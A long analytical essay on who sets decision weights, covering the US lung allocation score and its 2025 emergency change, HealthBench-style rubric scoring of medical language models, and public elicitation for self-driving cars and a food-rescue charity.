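OPTN then invited patients, professionals and the general public to take part in its AHP exercise, and 196 people had answered when it closed in October 2020. Most participants ranked placement efficiency low, except those from organ procurement organisations, which recover organs from donors and offer them to transplant hospitals. The table compares the results that Miller and Alcorn report with the weights the committee adopted.

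| Criterion | AHP exercise | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Survival on the waiting list | about 25% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | about 25% | 25% |
| Candidate biology | about 40% | 15% |
| Under 18 | 20% | 20% |
| Prior living donor | about 12% | 5% |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 10% |

It is hard to tell how far the committee departed from what participants wanted, because the figures from the exercise add up to 132 per cent and so can't all belong to one set of weights. The adopted weights look close to those figures for four of the six criteria. The figure for biology is the most doubtful, since the committee simulated two sets of weights that Miller and Alcorn describe as closest to the exercise, and both gave biology only 17 per cent.

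The committee said it gave prior living donors a lower weight because they very rarely need a lung, and 12 per cent for them would leave less for other criteria. This argument is weak because if all the other weights shrink in the same proportion, the exchange rates between them stay the same, and so does the order of patients who have never donated an organ. The higher weight would only have moved the few prior donors further up the list. The committee's better argument was that if a past donation has made someone sicker, the points for survival on the waiting list already reflect that.

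To choose between the remaining options, the committee used simulations by the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses national transplant data. *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system on US lung transplantation* (Valapour, Lehr and colleagues, 2022) describes the method. The simulations applied six sets of rules to patients who were on the waiting list in 2018 and 2019, modelling offers, acceptances and deaths, with ten runs per set. The sets differed in the weight on placement efficiency and in whether survival on the waiting list counted the same as survival after transplant or twice as much.

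| Waiting list : after transplant | Efficiency weight | Deaths on the waiting list | Died within two years of transplant | Median distance, miles | Lungs likely to travel by air |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | – | 435 | 23.4% | 195 | 81.3% |
| 1 : 1 | 10% | 260 | 23.4% | 353 | 79.0% |
| 1 : 1 | 15% | 269 | 23.6% | 283 | 73.1% |
| 1 : 1 | 20% | 280 | 24.1% | 236 | 69.4% |
| 2 : 1 | 10% | 231 | 23.7% | 345 | 78.2% |
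| 2 : 1 | 15% | 236 | 24.1% | 288 | 73.5% |
| 2 : 1 | 20% | 247 | 23.9% | 245 | 70.6% |

Under all six sets of weights, predicted deaths on the waiting list fell by at least 36 per cent, so the biggest predicted gain came from abandoning the old boundaries, regardless of the weights used. The committee chose the first set, which gave equal weight to the two kinds of survival and 10 per cent to efficiency.

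Miller and Alcorn say that equal weights gave the best combined survival, but a rough count from their results suggests that they led to more deaths overall than the 2:1 set with the same efficiency weight. In simulations of about 5,100 transplants each, the chosen equal-weight set had 29 more deaths on the waiting list and about 14 fewer in the two years after transplant. The case for equal weights must therefore depend on survival beyond two years, or on most participants in the AHP exercise having considered waiting-list and post-transplant survival equally important.

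### Who took part in the kidney exercise?

OPTN planned similar scores for other organs, and in early 2022 it ran an AHP exercise on kidneys. *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise* (Larkin, 2022) reports that 431 people took part. Transplant hospital professionals made up 65 per cent, other transplant, medical or research professionals 11 per cent, patients 10 per cent, staff of organ procurement organisations 8 per cent, and tissue-matching laboratory staff 6 per cent. Only 1 per cent belonged to the general public or another group. Most of the people counted as patients had already received a transplant or were relatives of recipients, so patients still waiting for a kidney, who had most to gain or lose from the result, were a minority even within that 10 per cent.

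Participants gave the highest priority to a patient who urgently needed a kidney because dialysis was no longer possible, and the lowest to a patient very close to the donor. Larkin warns that the overall ratings lean towards the views of hospital professionals and that the exercise was "not a public opinion survey". The report also gives results with each of the six groups weighted equally, which gives about four members of the public and others as much influence as about 280 hospital professionals.

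Participants compared short descriptions of patients, such as one who had waited 10 to 15 years, which was better than asking them to compare the bare terms "urgency" and "efficiency". But most descriptions gave only the favoured end of the range. Four days after the exercise opened, OPTN changed the wording for the very nearby patient, telling participants to assume that the other patient was so far away that the kidney would need a very long flight. People who had answered earlier may have imagined a much shorter trip.

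Some of the criteria also overlapped. Participants had to choose between a child and a patient likely to live a long time with the kidney, and one objected that a child would normally be expected to live longer. These weights had not been used to allocate any kidneys by November 2025, because OPTN had paused its work on scores for other organs.

### The blood type O error

Patients with blood type O can accept lungs only from type O donors, but patients of any blood type can accept type O lungs. Type O patients therefore need some priority to have an equal chance. The committee gave blood type 5 per cent of the score because the simulations suggested this was enough to even out most of the differences. A separate analysis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested that more than 10 per cent might overcompensate and leave patients with types A and AB worse off.

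Valapour and colleagues used a simulation to predict that type O patients would gain more than any other group. Their transplant rate would rise from 1.54 per patient-year to between 1.84 and 1.93, and their share of all recipients would rise from 45.6 per cent to just over 51 per cent. But the simulation contained an error, and the score that OPTN launched based on it disadvantaged type O patients.

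OPTN corrected the score on 27 September 2023, about six months after the launch. It left the weight on blood type at 5 per cent and changed the rating scale instead. Type O patients now received the full 5 points, type B 2.24, type A 0.30 and type AB none. The original design had used a steep curve for all three biological criteria. On the curve that still applies to height, a patient incompatible with half of all donors gets only 0.45 of the 5 points. With a curve like that, a 5 per cent weight helps type O patients very little, and nobody could tell this from the list of weights.

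The correction did not fully solve the problem. In October 2025, the lung committee was still looking for ways to increase the transplant rate for type O patients (OPTN, 2025). *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review of the score's early results, also found that disparities persisted for these patients. Overall, it reported more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with no loss of short-term survival after transplant.

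The simulations also underestimated travel distance. They predicted a median of 353 miles with the chosen weights. The lung committee's chair gave the latest median as 500 at the committee's meeting on 13 November 2025, according to the meeting summary (OPTN 2025).

None of this shows that the AHP participants reported their values inaccurately. They could judge how much priority hard-to-match patients deserved, but working out how many points would give patients that priority required a model of the waiting list. That model was wrong about blood type, and OPTN corrected the error only after six months of real allocation.

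### The emergency vote of November 2025

By 2024, about 15 per cent of lungs were going to patients out of list order. An organ procurement organisation may skip patients to place an organ quickly, for example after a hospital turns it down at the last moment. The score's weights then no longer decide who gets the lungs.

In October 2025, HRSA reported that allocation out of sequence had risen since the lung score was introduced. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) reports that the board then told the lung committee to simplify allocation before doing anything more about blood type. The theory was that the score had brought patients from too many distant hospitals to the top of the list, and that staff skipped patients because dealing with so many hospitals was slow and complicated. Giving nearby patients more points would shorten journeys and reduce the number of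 hospitals involved.

The committee had only a few weeks. It simulated three new rating scales for distance, each with several weights. The results are in the minutes of 17 November (OPTN, 2025), and the table shows the combinations the committee voted on.

| Option | Share of points left at 1,000 miles | Efficiency weight | Hospitals among the first 25 patients (median) | Deaths on the waiting list |
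|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing score | 72% | 10% | 16 | – |
| Scale 1 | 50% | 18% | 14 | stable |
| Scale 2 | 25% | 15% | 14 | slight rise, within the margin of error |
| Scale 3 | 25% | 10% | 15 | more noticeable rise |

Each option cut the median distance by about 100 miles. Deaths rose most clearly under scale 3, which kept the weight at 10 per cent but gave full points to everyone within 100 miles of the donor. Someone who compared only the weights would have expected scale 3 to have the least effect.

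All 12 members who voted wanted to leave the score alone and monitor the trend. The vice chair then asked which option they would choose if the board insisted on a change. Nine picked scale 2 with a weight of 15 per cent, and three abstained. On 20 November the board adopted that option as an emergency measure, by 30 votes to 2.

The board's official reason was to reduce complexity and make organisations follow the list. HRSA's representatives had told the committee that compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the score had changed allocation most, and hardly at all in the West. They also said that skipping patients exposed the network to legal claims, which diverted money from patient care. Some board members doubted that the recent improvement would last once the extra scrutiny ended (OPTN, 2025). They also discussed how the decision would affect restarting work on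 the other organs.

### What the change did to distance

OPTN described the change as an increase in the weight on placement efficiency from 10 to 15 per cent, with all other weights reduced in proportion. The weight on waiting-list survival, for example, fell from 25 to 23.61 per cent. The board's resolution gives the new percentage but does not describe the new rating scale, which matters more, as the published formulas show.

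The old score had two parts, each worth up to 5 points. A patient at the donor's own hospital got all 10. For a patient m miles away, where m is more than 90, the travel part was

5 × (1 − [6.3m + 247.63(m − 43.44) − 104.44(m − 67.17) − 128.34(m − 86.9)]/116,989.1)

At 1,000 miles the square bracket comes to about 28,561, which leaves 3.78 points. The proximity part was

5 × 0.875/(1 + e^(0.0025(m − 1,500)))

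or 3.40 points at 1,000 miles. The total was 7.18, so the distant patient was 2.82 points behind.

The new score has a single scale. A patient at the donor's hospital gets 15 points. Between 400 and 1,000 miles, the formula is

15 × (0.85 − 0.6(m − 400)/600)

which gives 15 × 0.25 = 3.75 points at 1,000 miles. The gap is now 11.25 points, four times as large as before. The table separates the effect of the weight from the effect of the scale.

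| Distance, miles | Old scale, old weight | Old scale, new weight | New scale, new weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.00 | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| 100 | 8.84 | 13.26 | 13.20 |
| 400 | 8.43 | 12.65 | 12.75 |
| 700 | 7.90 | 11.86 | 8.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.18 | 10.77 | 3.75 |
| **Gap, 0 to 1,000** | **2.82** | **4.23** | **11.25** |

The higher weight alone would have widened the gap to 4.23 points. The new scale accounts for the rest of the increase, almost all of it between 400 and 1,000 miles. At the committee's meeting on 13 November, the vice chair cited the 2023 blood type correction as proof of how powerful a rating scale can be, and worried that a steeper scale would move allocation back towards the old circles.

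The change is easier to judge as a trade-off between distance and urgency. Suppose one patient is at the donor's hospital and will probably survive the next year without a transplant, while another is 1,000 miles away, and they differ only in distance and urgency. The old formula ranked the distant patient first if she could expect to live less than about 216 days of that year, but the new one does so only if she can expect to live less than about 79.

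The new formula can also cancel the advantage given to type O patients. Suppose a type O donor's lungs are available, and a type O patient 1,000 miles away competes with an otherwise identical type AB patient at the donor's hospital. The type O patient used to lead by 2.2 points and now trails by 6.5. But a child still outranks an otherwise identical adult at any distance up to 1,000 miles, because being under 18 adds 18.89 points.

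A public exercise had supported a weight of about 10 per cent for efficiency. Nobody asked its participants, or any other sample of patients, whether they would accept these new exchange rates.

### The objections

The lung committee objected mainly that the problem was already shrinking. By the time of the vote, out-of-sequence lung allocation had fallen nearly to its level before the score was introduced, without any change to the formula. Members therefore wanted three to six more months of data. They also wanted OPTN to carry out efficiency measures that the board had already approved.

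They also doubted that the change would work. No simulation could test whether staff would follow the new list more often, because the model does not predict when people break the rules. One member pointed out that each hospital has an hour to answer the first notice and then 30 minutes for each patient, so working through 20 patients could take 11 hours wherever those patients are. A representative of the transplant registry warned that the change might even increase out-of-sequence allocation, since hospitals might try to make up for the access that their short or type O patients had lost.

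The greatest worry was harm to patients. The committee had said it would not support any policy that increased deaths on the waiting list, and the simulations suggested a small increase. They also showed slightly fewer transplants for children and for the shortest patients, who are often women and already wait longer. HRSA's representative replied that the estimated rise in deaths was small and partly speculative, because the data came from 2024, when many lungs were not allocated in list order. This criticism is fair, but it applies equally to the benefits the simulations predicted.

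Opponents outside the committee also attacked the procedure. In February, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), supported by 17 other patient groups, asked why the board had overridden its own experts and when patients would have a say. In June, the International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT, 2026), a professional body, "strongly" opposed the change, arguing that the situation did not justify an emergency measure and that OPTN had not completed the modelling the committee requested.

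ISHLT also notes that out-of-sequence allocation of livers and kidneys rose after OPTN began sharing those organs over wider areas, although neither organ had a composite score. This suggests that the score itself did not cause the problem. But it also partly supports the board, because giving more points to nearby patients reduces wide sharing. The board's theory is plausible, and a ranking that staff often ignore does not put anyone's values into practice. But the board lacked evidence that this change would make staff follow the ranking, and that the gain would be worth the possible deaths.

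### The outcome so far

The new score took effect on 7 May 2026, and HRSA's *May 2026 update* (2026) invited public comments until 3 July. Under the board's resolution, the change expires after twelve months, in May 2027, unless the board permanently adopts, amends or replaces it after considering the comments.

Many of the comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* came from patients and families who wanted the old weights back. One woman with a rare lung disease and very high antibody levels, whom several hospitals had rejected, wrote that she feared a long wait under the new score. OPTN says the change will not completely end allocation out of sequence.

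At a board meeting on 5 June, a member asked for public figures on out-of-sequence allocation by organ, so that people could judge the effect on lungs. HRSA was still working on the figures, according to OPTN (2026). Another member complained that no new comments had appeared since 22 May, which staff traced to a fault on the web page.

OPTN plans to give the lung committee selected figures every month and a detailed report every three months, with separate results by blood type, height, age and region. The effect will still be hard to measure. Before the vote, HRSA's representative suggested that two months of data would show whether the change was working. The registry's representative replied that too few patients die on the waiting list to give a reliable answer that soon, and that patients who survive a longer wait may still be much sicker when they reach surgery.

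The rate of out-of-sequence allocation had already fallen under the old weights, so a low rate under the new ones would not prove that they had worked. OPTN's evaluation plan treats August 2025 to May 2026 as a separate period of "increased AOOS [allocation out of sequence] awareness". Comparing the rate under the new score with the rates in that period and in the years before it should help to separate the effect of the formula from the effect of closer scrutiny.

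## Who sets the weights when medical language models are graded?

The American lung score has only a few weights, which a committee debated in public, whereas tests of medical language models contain tens of thousands, most of them set by doctors for one conversation each. The best-known is HealthBench, released by OpenAI in May 2025. A literature survey, *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries took part, and *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that they contributed over 11 months. National Law Review's *HealthBench* gives the number of different criteria as 48,562.

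HealthBench consists of 5,000 realistic conversations, each ending with a message that the model must answer. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, with roughly ten criteria. As HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains, a criterion might be a fact the answer should include or jargon it should avoid. Each criterion carries between −10 and +10 points. A second language model, the grader, decides whether the answer meets each one, and the score is

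score = (points for all criteria met) / (sum of the positive points available)

A single answer can score below zero, but the published result is an average over all conversations, and a negative average is reported as 0. In additive-model terms, each criterion has two levels, met and not met, and its points are the weight on the swing from not met to met.

OpenAI also had physicians check some of the grading. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 of the physicians. Usually two physicians judged the same answer against the same criterion, and they disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. They marked criteria as met 77 per cent of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would have disagreed in about 35 per cent of cases. Physicians disagreed in 28.0 per cent of cases when the conversation lacked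 information or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2 per cent when it left no uncertainty. OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

This check covered only 34 standard criteria that recur across conversations. Physicians judged only whether an answer met a criterion, not how many points the criterion deserved, so the check does not show whether a second doctor would have chosen the same weights.

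### One rubric worked through

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to an open-source program that runs the test, illustrates the scoring with a 45-year-old woman who has type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is afraid of needles and low blood sugar. The table applies the guide's sample rubric to two hypothetical answers. Answer A covers everything she needs to know, but also tells her she will need 40 units of insulin a night, a made-up figure. Answer B contains nothing made up and includes both pieces of safety advice, but does not explain why she needs insulin or discuss her fear of needles.

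| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | +5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gives safety monitoring instructions | +7 | 7 | 7 |
| Addresses fear of needles | +6 | 6 | 0 |
| Recommends consulting her doctor about doses | +4 | 4 | 4 |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 | −8 | 0 |
| Is too technical | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total, out of 22** | | **14** | **11** |
| **Score** | | **64%** | **50%** |

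Answer A wins although its invented dose could cause dangerously low blood sugar. The explanation and the reassurance about needles earn 11 points, which outweigh the 8-point penalty. If the penalty doubles to 16, A's total falls to 6 and its score to 27 per cent, well behind B.

HealthBench's scale does not allow a penalty of 16, and even the maximum of 10 would leave A ahead, by 55 per cent to 50. A physician who thought B was better would have to lower the points for helpful advice or penalise the invented dose under a second criterion. Halving all the positive points has the same effect as doubling the penalty, because only the ratio between them matters.

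The effect of a penalty also depends on how many helpful criteria the physician wrote. In this rubric, making up clinical information lowers the score by 8/22, or 36 percentage points. If the rubric had 50 positive points, the same mistake would lower it by 16. A physician who adds more helpful criteria therefore reduces the effect of every penalty, probably without intending to.

Averaging over conversations dilutes serious mistakes further. Inspect Evals lists 482 conversations about emergency referrals, 9.6 per cent of the total. A model that scored 20 percentage points worse on all of them would lose less than 2 points overall. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* notes that worst-case performance on HealthBench is about a third lower, which the average does not show.

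### The successors and their scores

Scores on the original HealthBench rose quickly, from 32.0 per cent for GPT-4o to 67.2 per cent for GPT-5 with reasoning, as reported by OpenAI. By November 2026 the test no longer distinguished well between models. The InclusionMed Collaboration's *InclusionMed* (2026), which combines several medical tests into an index, left HealthBench out because the scores of eight very different models had a standard deviation of no more than 4 points.

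OpenAI's newer test, HealthBench Professional, covers questions from clinicians. According to *MDIA* (2026), it has 525 cases selected from 15,079 conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports launch scores of 59.0 for ChatGPT for Clinicians, 48.1 for the underlying GPT-5.4, and 43.7 for doctors with unlimited time and web access. In InclusionMed's results from November 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored highest in each of six specialties, with scores from 56.5 in paediatrics to 74.0 in obstetrics and gynaecology.

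Those results also show that an overall score can hide large differences in safety and ethics. The ten best models in the index scored between 21.0 and 62.5 on tasks in this area, and the lowest scorer, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, still ranked sixth overall.

Doctors who wrote answers without AI scored only 13 per cent on the original HealthBench, according to Inspect Evals, while those who could use models from April 2025 scored 48 per cent. Much of the gap may reflect the length of the answers, since thoroughness accounts for 39 per cent of HealthBench's criteria and doctors tend to write briefly. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, experts' answers averaged 94 words, compared with 200 to 500 for typical model answers. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length.

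The points may not be accurate in the sense used for value weights. Doctors' own answers earn few of them, which is odd if the rubric reflects what doctors value. Perhaps doctors know what an ideal answer contains but have no time to write it. Or perhaps, when asked to list criteria, they include many items they would not mind a colleague leaving out. OpenAI could find out by showing doctors pairs such as A and B and asking which they prefer.

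### Tests that count harm separately

Other developers have tried to stop helpful remarks from hiding harm in a model's score. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a test with 100 clinical cases and 1,000 variants of them. Twenty-nine physicians made 12,747 annotations judging whether particular actions, such as ordering a scan or starting a drug, would benefit or harm the patient. The test counts harm from leaving out a necessary action as well as from recommending a dangerous one. It also measures the harm of doing nothing, so a model cannot look safe by recommending very little. In HealthBench, an omission usually only forfeits points, and the number of points is all that distinguishes a missing courtesy from a missing treatment.

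*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) scores safety separately from accuracy. Clinicians labelled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions, marking which would be high-risk errors, which would be unsafe and which contradicted the evidence. Harmless and dangerous wrong answers lower a model's accuracy score equally, but the safety results distinguish between them. Safety did not rise in step with accuracy, and it depended more on how the models were deployed, such as what evidence they received, than on model family.

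Reporting accuracy and safety separately helps a hospital choose when one product is better on both. When one is more accurate and the other safer, the hospital has to make the trade-off itself because the test's designers did not. For the insulin answers, it would see 22 helpful points and one invention for A, and 11 helpful points and no inventions for B.

WHBench says its points reflect clinical severity and deducts 5 for a failure on its main safety criterion, but a model can still offset that loss with points earned elsewhere. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) thought averages reward scattered partial correctness, so *ClinConsensus* uses a threshold. Each of its Chinese cases has 30 equally weighted criteria, and an answer gets no credit unless it meets at least 10, about the average for physicians' own answers. However, an answer that meets 20 criteria scores the same whether it leaves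 out a trivial detail or a vital warning. Zheng and colleagues leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

### HealthBench by the standards of health technology assessment

HealthBench partly meets the requirement to state ranges. A physician who gives 7 points to "provides safety monitoring instructions" is weighing an improvement from no instructions to some, which is clearer than rating the importance of safety in general. But many criteria cover mistakes that differ greatly in severity. Under the sample rubric, a response would lose 8 points for inventing either an insulin dose or a detail of the woman's family history. The scale also has no fixed reference points, such as full health and death in health-state valuation, so one physician's −8 may mean something quite different from another's.

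Physicians, not patients, set these points, even for criteria such as reassurance about needles. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a newer test, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. The announcement includes a section on users' perspectives but credits the experts with the test itself. HTA researchers would ask users to choose between pairs of answers and derive the points from those choices.

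Nobody has tested whether the points are stable, either. With 5,000 conversations, random differences between physicians probably cancel out, as they did in group averages when researchers compared weighting techniques. But if most physicians set penalties too low, or write many criteria that reward helpfulness and few that penalize harm, averaging won't correct the error. Every model's score would be distorted in the same direction, and models that take risks may rank too high.

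InclusionMed shows how a test of whether a ranking holds under different weights could work, although its developers have proposed one but not yet run it. Its index gives five benchmarks 20 per cent each, and Gemini 4 Argon leads Claude Opus 5.5 by 49.1 to 48.9. One of the five, CHI-Bench, covers administrative work such as insurance approvals. If its weight falls to 10 per cent and the other four share the rest equally, Opus leads by 52.3 to 52.0. A hospital that wants help with patient care rather than paperwork therefore has no reason to accept the original ranking, which depends on how much administrative work counts.

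Outsiders can change HealthBench's weights more easily than those of most official scores. The rubrics are public, and the Inspect program accepts a local copy of the data, so a patient group could double every penalty and recalculate the results. But the group couldn't change the scores that OpenAI publishes or that companies advertise. PMLiVE's press release *Medscape Reports Strong AI Benchmark Results, Details Proprietary ClinVal Framework* promotes a medical information company's results on HealthBench Professional and a second version of NOHARM.

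### Should experts write the points?

OpenAI wants scores to reflect real-world impact and go beyond exam questions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. That goal favours criteria written for each conversation, because the right advice about chest pain depends on who has it and what they have already said. Experts also seem to write better criteria than models. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a comparison in which replacing model-written criteria with expert ones made automated graders about 27 per cent more accurate. A published rubric also lets critics see what the developers rewarded, which is impossible when a panel only rates answers from 1 to 10.

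*GAPS* (2025) objects that humans wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria "without a transparent rationale" for prioritizing one over another, and with no formal link to medical evidence. The objection about evidence is weaker for the newer HealthBench Professional. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) used a language model, with manual checks, to compare that test's 1,135 criteria with clinical guidelines. Guidelines supported 881 of the 985 criteria that concerned medicine and contradicted 28.

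A guideline can support including a warning in the answer, but it doesn't establish whether that warning deserves 4 points or 9, so the complaint about weights still applies. GAPS derives its own rubrics automatically from guidelines and the strength of their evidence, which makes the criteria easier to trace. But strong evidence that a drug causes mild nausea doesn't make nausea matter more to patients, so someone still has to judge how bad each outcome is.

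*MDIA* points out a possible conflict of interest, since OpenAI sells models and also issues HealthBench Professional. OpenAI's models do especially well on this test. GPT-6 Astra led in all six of its specialties but came only fourth in InclusionMed's overall index. GPT-6 Astra may be better at the kind of question used in HealthBench Professional. OpenAI may also train its models towards the qualities that its rubrics reward, and the grader, GPT-5.4, may favour answers like its own. The published scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Independent graders and rubric points set by outsiders would help.

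The points matter even more when developers use them in training. *Cura 1T* (2026) describes a medical model trained to include the rubric items that its base model had left out. The first round of training raised its HealthBench Professional score from 50.3 to 60.1 per cent, but its score fell by 25 percentage points on the conversations where it had become worse. The developers rejected that version despite its higher total and trained again with cleaner examples. The final model scored 66.2 per cent.

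## Do the methods work outside health care?

Elicited weights have been most useful in health care when four conditions held. Researchers could identify the people a decision would affect and question a sample of them. They could describe the outcomes, such as a glucose reading that may be off by 0.6 mmol/L, precisely enough for people to compare them. Trials or patient records showed how likely each outcome was. And a body such as NICE or the FDA had the authority to act on the answers.

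Weights are hard to justify if nobody knows who the decision will affect, and hard to interpret if respondents have to imagine the outcomes. Even accurate weights can't settle a decision without probabilities. A ward willing to accept nine false alarms to detect one case still needs to know which patients have a risk of at least 10 per cent. The weights also won't affect the decision unless someone has the authority to use them. Health care often fails to meet these conditions too, especially when software runs in the background on everyone's records. Other sectors tend to fail on different conditions, so a method that works for glucose monitors may not work for cars or chatbots.

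### Automated vehicles

In the largest elicitation exercise on any AI system, described in *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), visitors to a website chose who should die in an unavoidable self-driving car crash. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. More than 2.3 million people made about 40 million choices. Awad and colleagues applied conjoint analysis to these choices, much as health researchers analyse a discrete choice experiment.

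The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters' probability of being spared was 0.49 higher than old characters', so users choosing between the two spared the young about three times in four. Users also favoured executives over homeless people and fit people over less fit people. Countries fell into three clusters, and the preference for the young was much weaker in the cluster that contains Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The users had chosen to visit the website, so they didn't necessarily represent their countries.

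The scenarios left out probability by making every character's age and fate certain. Awad and colleagues call this technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. A real car might estimate that braking gives a pedestrian a 30 per cent chance of dying, while swerving gives a passenger a 10 per cent chance. We can use answers about certain deaths to decide this case only if people consider a 30 per cent risk exactly three times as bad as a 10 per cent risk. Awad and colleagues did not ask participants whether they do.

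Some of the researchers still wanted to automate decisions from the data. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports that Awad described the experiment's original purpose as purely descriptive, but he and two colleagues also helped write *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017). That paper proposes learning a weighted sum from each user's choices and averaging these sums across the population. The car would score its options with the average weights and choose the one with the highest score.

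Averaging voters' weights gives minorities less influence than their share of the vote, according to *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023). Suppose 70 per cent of voters care only about age and 30 per cent care only about the number of victims, so the average weights are 0.7 and 0.3. When the groups disagree, the minority wins only if the difference in the number of victims is more than 2.33 times (0.7/0.3) the difference in age, with each measured as a share of its range. If every size of difference is equally likely on both criteria, the minority wins about 21 per cent of disputes.

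*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) raises a more basic objection that a fairer voting rule would not answer: people's preferences may rest on something other than ethical judgement, and a self-driving car designed to follow them would inherit their biases. The preference for executives over homeless people is an obvious example.

An ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry rejected such weights. Its 14 members included lawyers, engineers, a Catholic bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. They held five plenary meetings, heard outside experts and went on test drives, but their published procedure includes no public survey. *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) puts human life above animals and property, as most Moral Machine users did, but prohibits any distinction between victims by age, sex, or physical or mental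 constitution. It allows software to be programmed in general to reduce the number of injuries, but not to offset one victim against another.

The government included the ban in its 2021 bill on driverless vehicles, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2021). If a vehicle cannot avoid endangering one person or another, its accident avoidance system must not weigh them by personal features. Millions of answers in favour of sparing the young had no visible effect on the rule. Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers need not follow the public here, though they predict a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices children. Better data on preferences can't settle whether some criteria should be excluded from trade-offs altogether.

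The commission also doubted that the technology could apply such weights, because cars could not yet reliably assess the consequences of a crash, as textbook dilemmas assume they can.

Elicitation is better suited to the more ordinary decision of how readily a car should treat an uncertain shape as a pedestrian. *What should AI see?* (2022) reports a public survey on how bad it is for a car's software to confuse one kind of object with another. These ratings work like the exchange rate behind a clinical alarm. If missing a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as braking for nothing, the car should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian is at least 1 per cent. People who answered as passengers gave significantly different ratings from those who answered as other road users, and the difference affected how reliably the software detected pedestrians. Elicitation suits this decision because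 the software supplies the probabilities and respondents can easily picture both errors. However, nobody with authority over cars had agreed to use the answers, and a manufacturer that surveyed only its customers would hear mostly from passengers.

### How safe is safe enough?

Before a government licenses self-driving vehicles, it has to decide how safe they must be. In a study published in 2019, Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people in Tianjin, China, about this. Some judged whether various levels of traffic risk were acceptable from self-driving vehicles, and others did the same for human drivers. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe to be tolerable to the same share of people. Half the respondents hoped for a traffic risk about 100 times lower than the existing one.

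These answers are more useful than the crash dilemmas because they concern a level of risk that a regulator can set. But it takes a lot of driving to show that a vehicle meets it. If a fleet causes F deaths per kilometre on average, the chance that it drives n kilometres without a death is

P(no deaths) = e^(−F·n)

If cars cause F deaths per kilometre on average, the chance that they drive n kilometres without a death falls to 5 per cent when n is about 3/F. Suppose human drivers cause 4 deaths per billion kilometres, and the public wants automated vehicles to cause no more than 1. A manufacturer would need 3 billion kilometres without a death to show this with 95 per cent confidence. A fleet of 30,000 cars that each drive 100,000 kilometres a year could do it in a year. Showing that they were 100 times as safe as human drivers would take the same fleet 25 years, and a major software update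 could make the earlier evidence obsolete. Regulators can get answers sooner by counting minor crashes, but they then have to assume that fewer minor crashes mean fewer deaths.

A comparison with human drivers must also specify which drivers, since the average includes people who are drunk or texting. In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a standard ministers regard as better than average. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, a law firm's summary, describes ten draft principles for applying this standard. Anyone could comment on them until September 2026, and the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) said that no technical expertise was needed. The government also commissioned deliberative research on how people understand safety and "careful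 and competent" driving, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026).

The public can therefore influence how officials interpret the standard, but the draft principles are not weights derived from the public's answers. The government had already decided that explainability did not need its own principle, as Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) reports. An open consultation also attracts people with strong views or a commercial interest, so counting the replies would not measure what the public will accept.

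China's new rules, which take effect in July 2027, require automated systems to match the safety of human drivers, according to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Tianjin's residents wanted a higher standard, but the government may still be right to set this one. If it could license vehicles twice as safe as human drivers today but waited until they were four times as safe, people would die in crashes that the available vehicles would have prevented. A survey that covers only acceptable risk leaves out these deaths, much as a health survey can leave out the benefit other patients would have gained from the same money.

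### Public and charitable services

412 Food Rescue, a food charity in Pittsburgh, came closer to meeting the conditions than the car industry has. It collects surplus food and has to decide which of several hundred organisations, such as food pantries, should get each donation. In WeBuildAI, a project that Min Kyung Lee and colleagues published in 2019, a few dozen donors, delivery volunteers, charity employees and representatives of recipient organisations helped build an algorithm for this choice.

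The project learned a separate model for each participant instead of a single set of average weights. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients, and many answered up to 100 such questions. According to *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, the models predicted people's choices between two recipients with roughly 90 per cent accuracy. When a donation arrived, every model ranked the possible recipients. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) explains that the project then combined the rankings using the Borda rule, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it.

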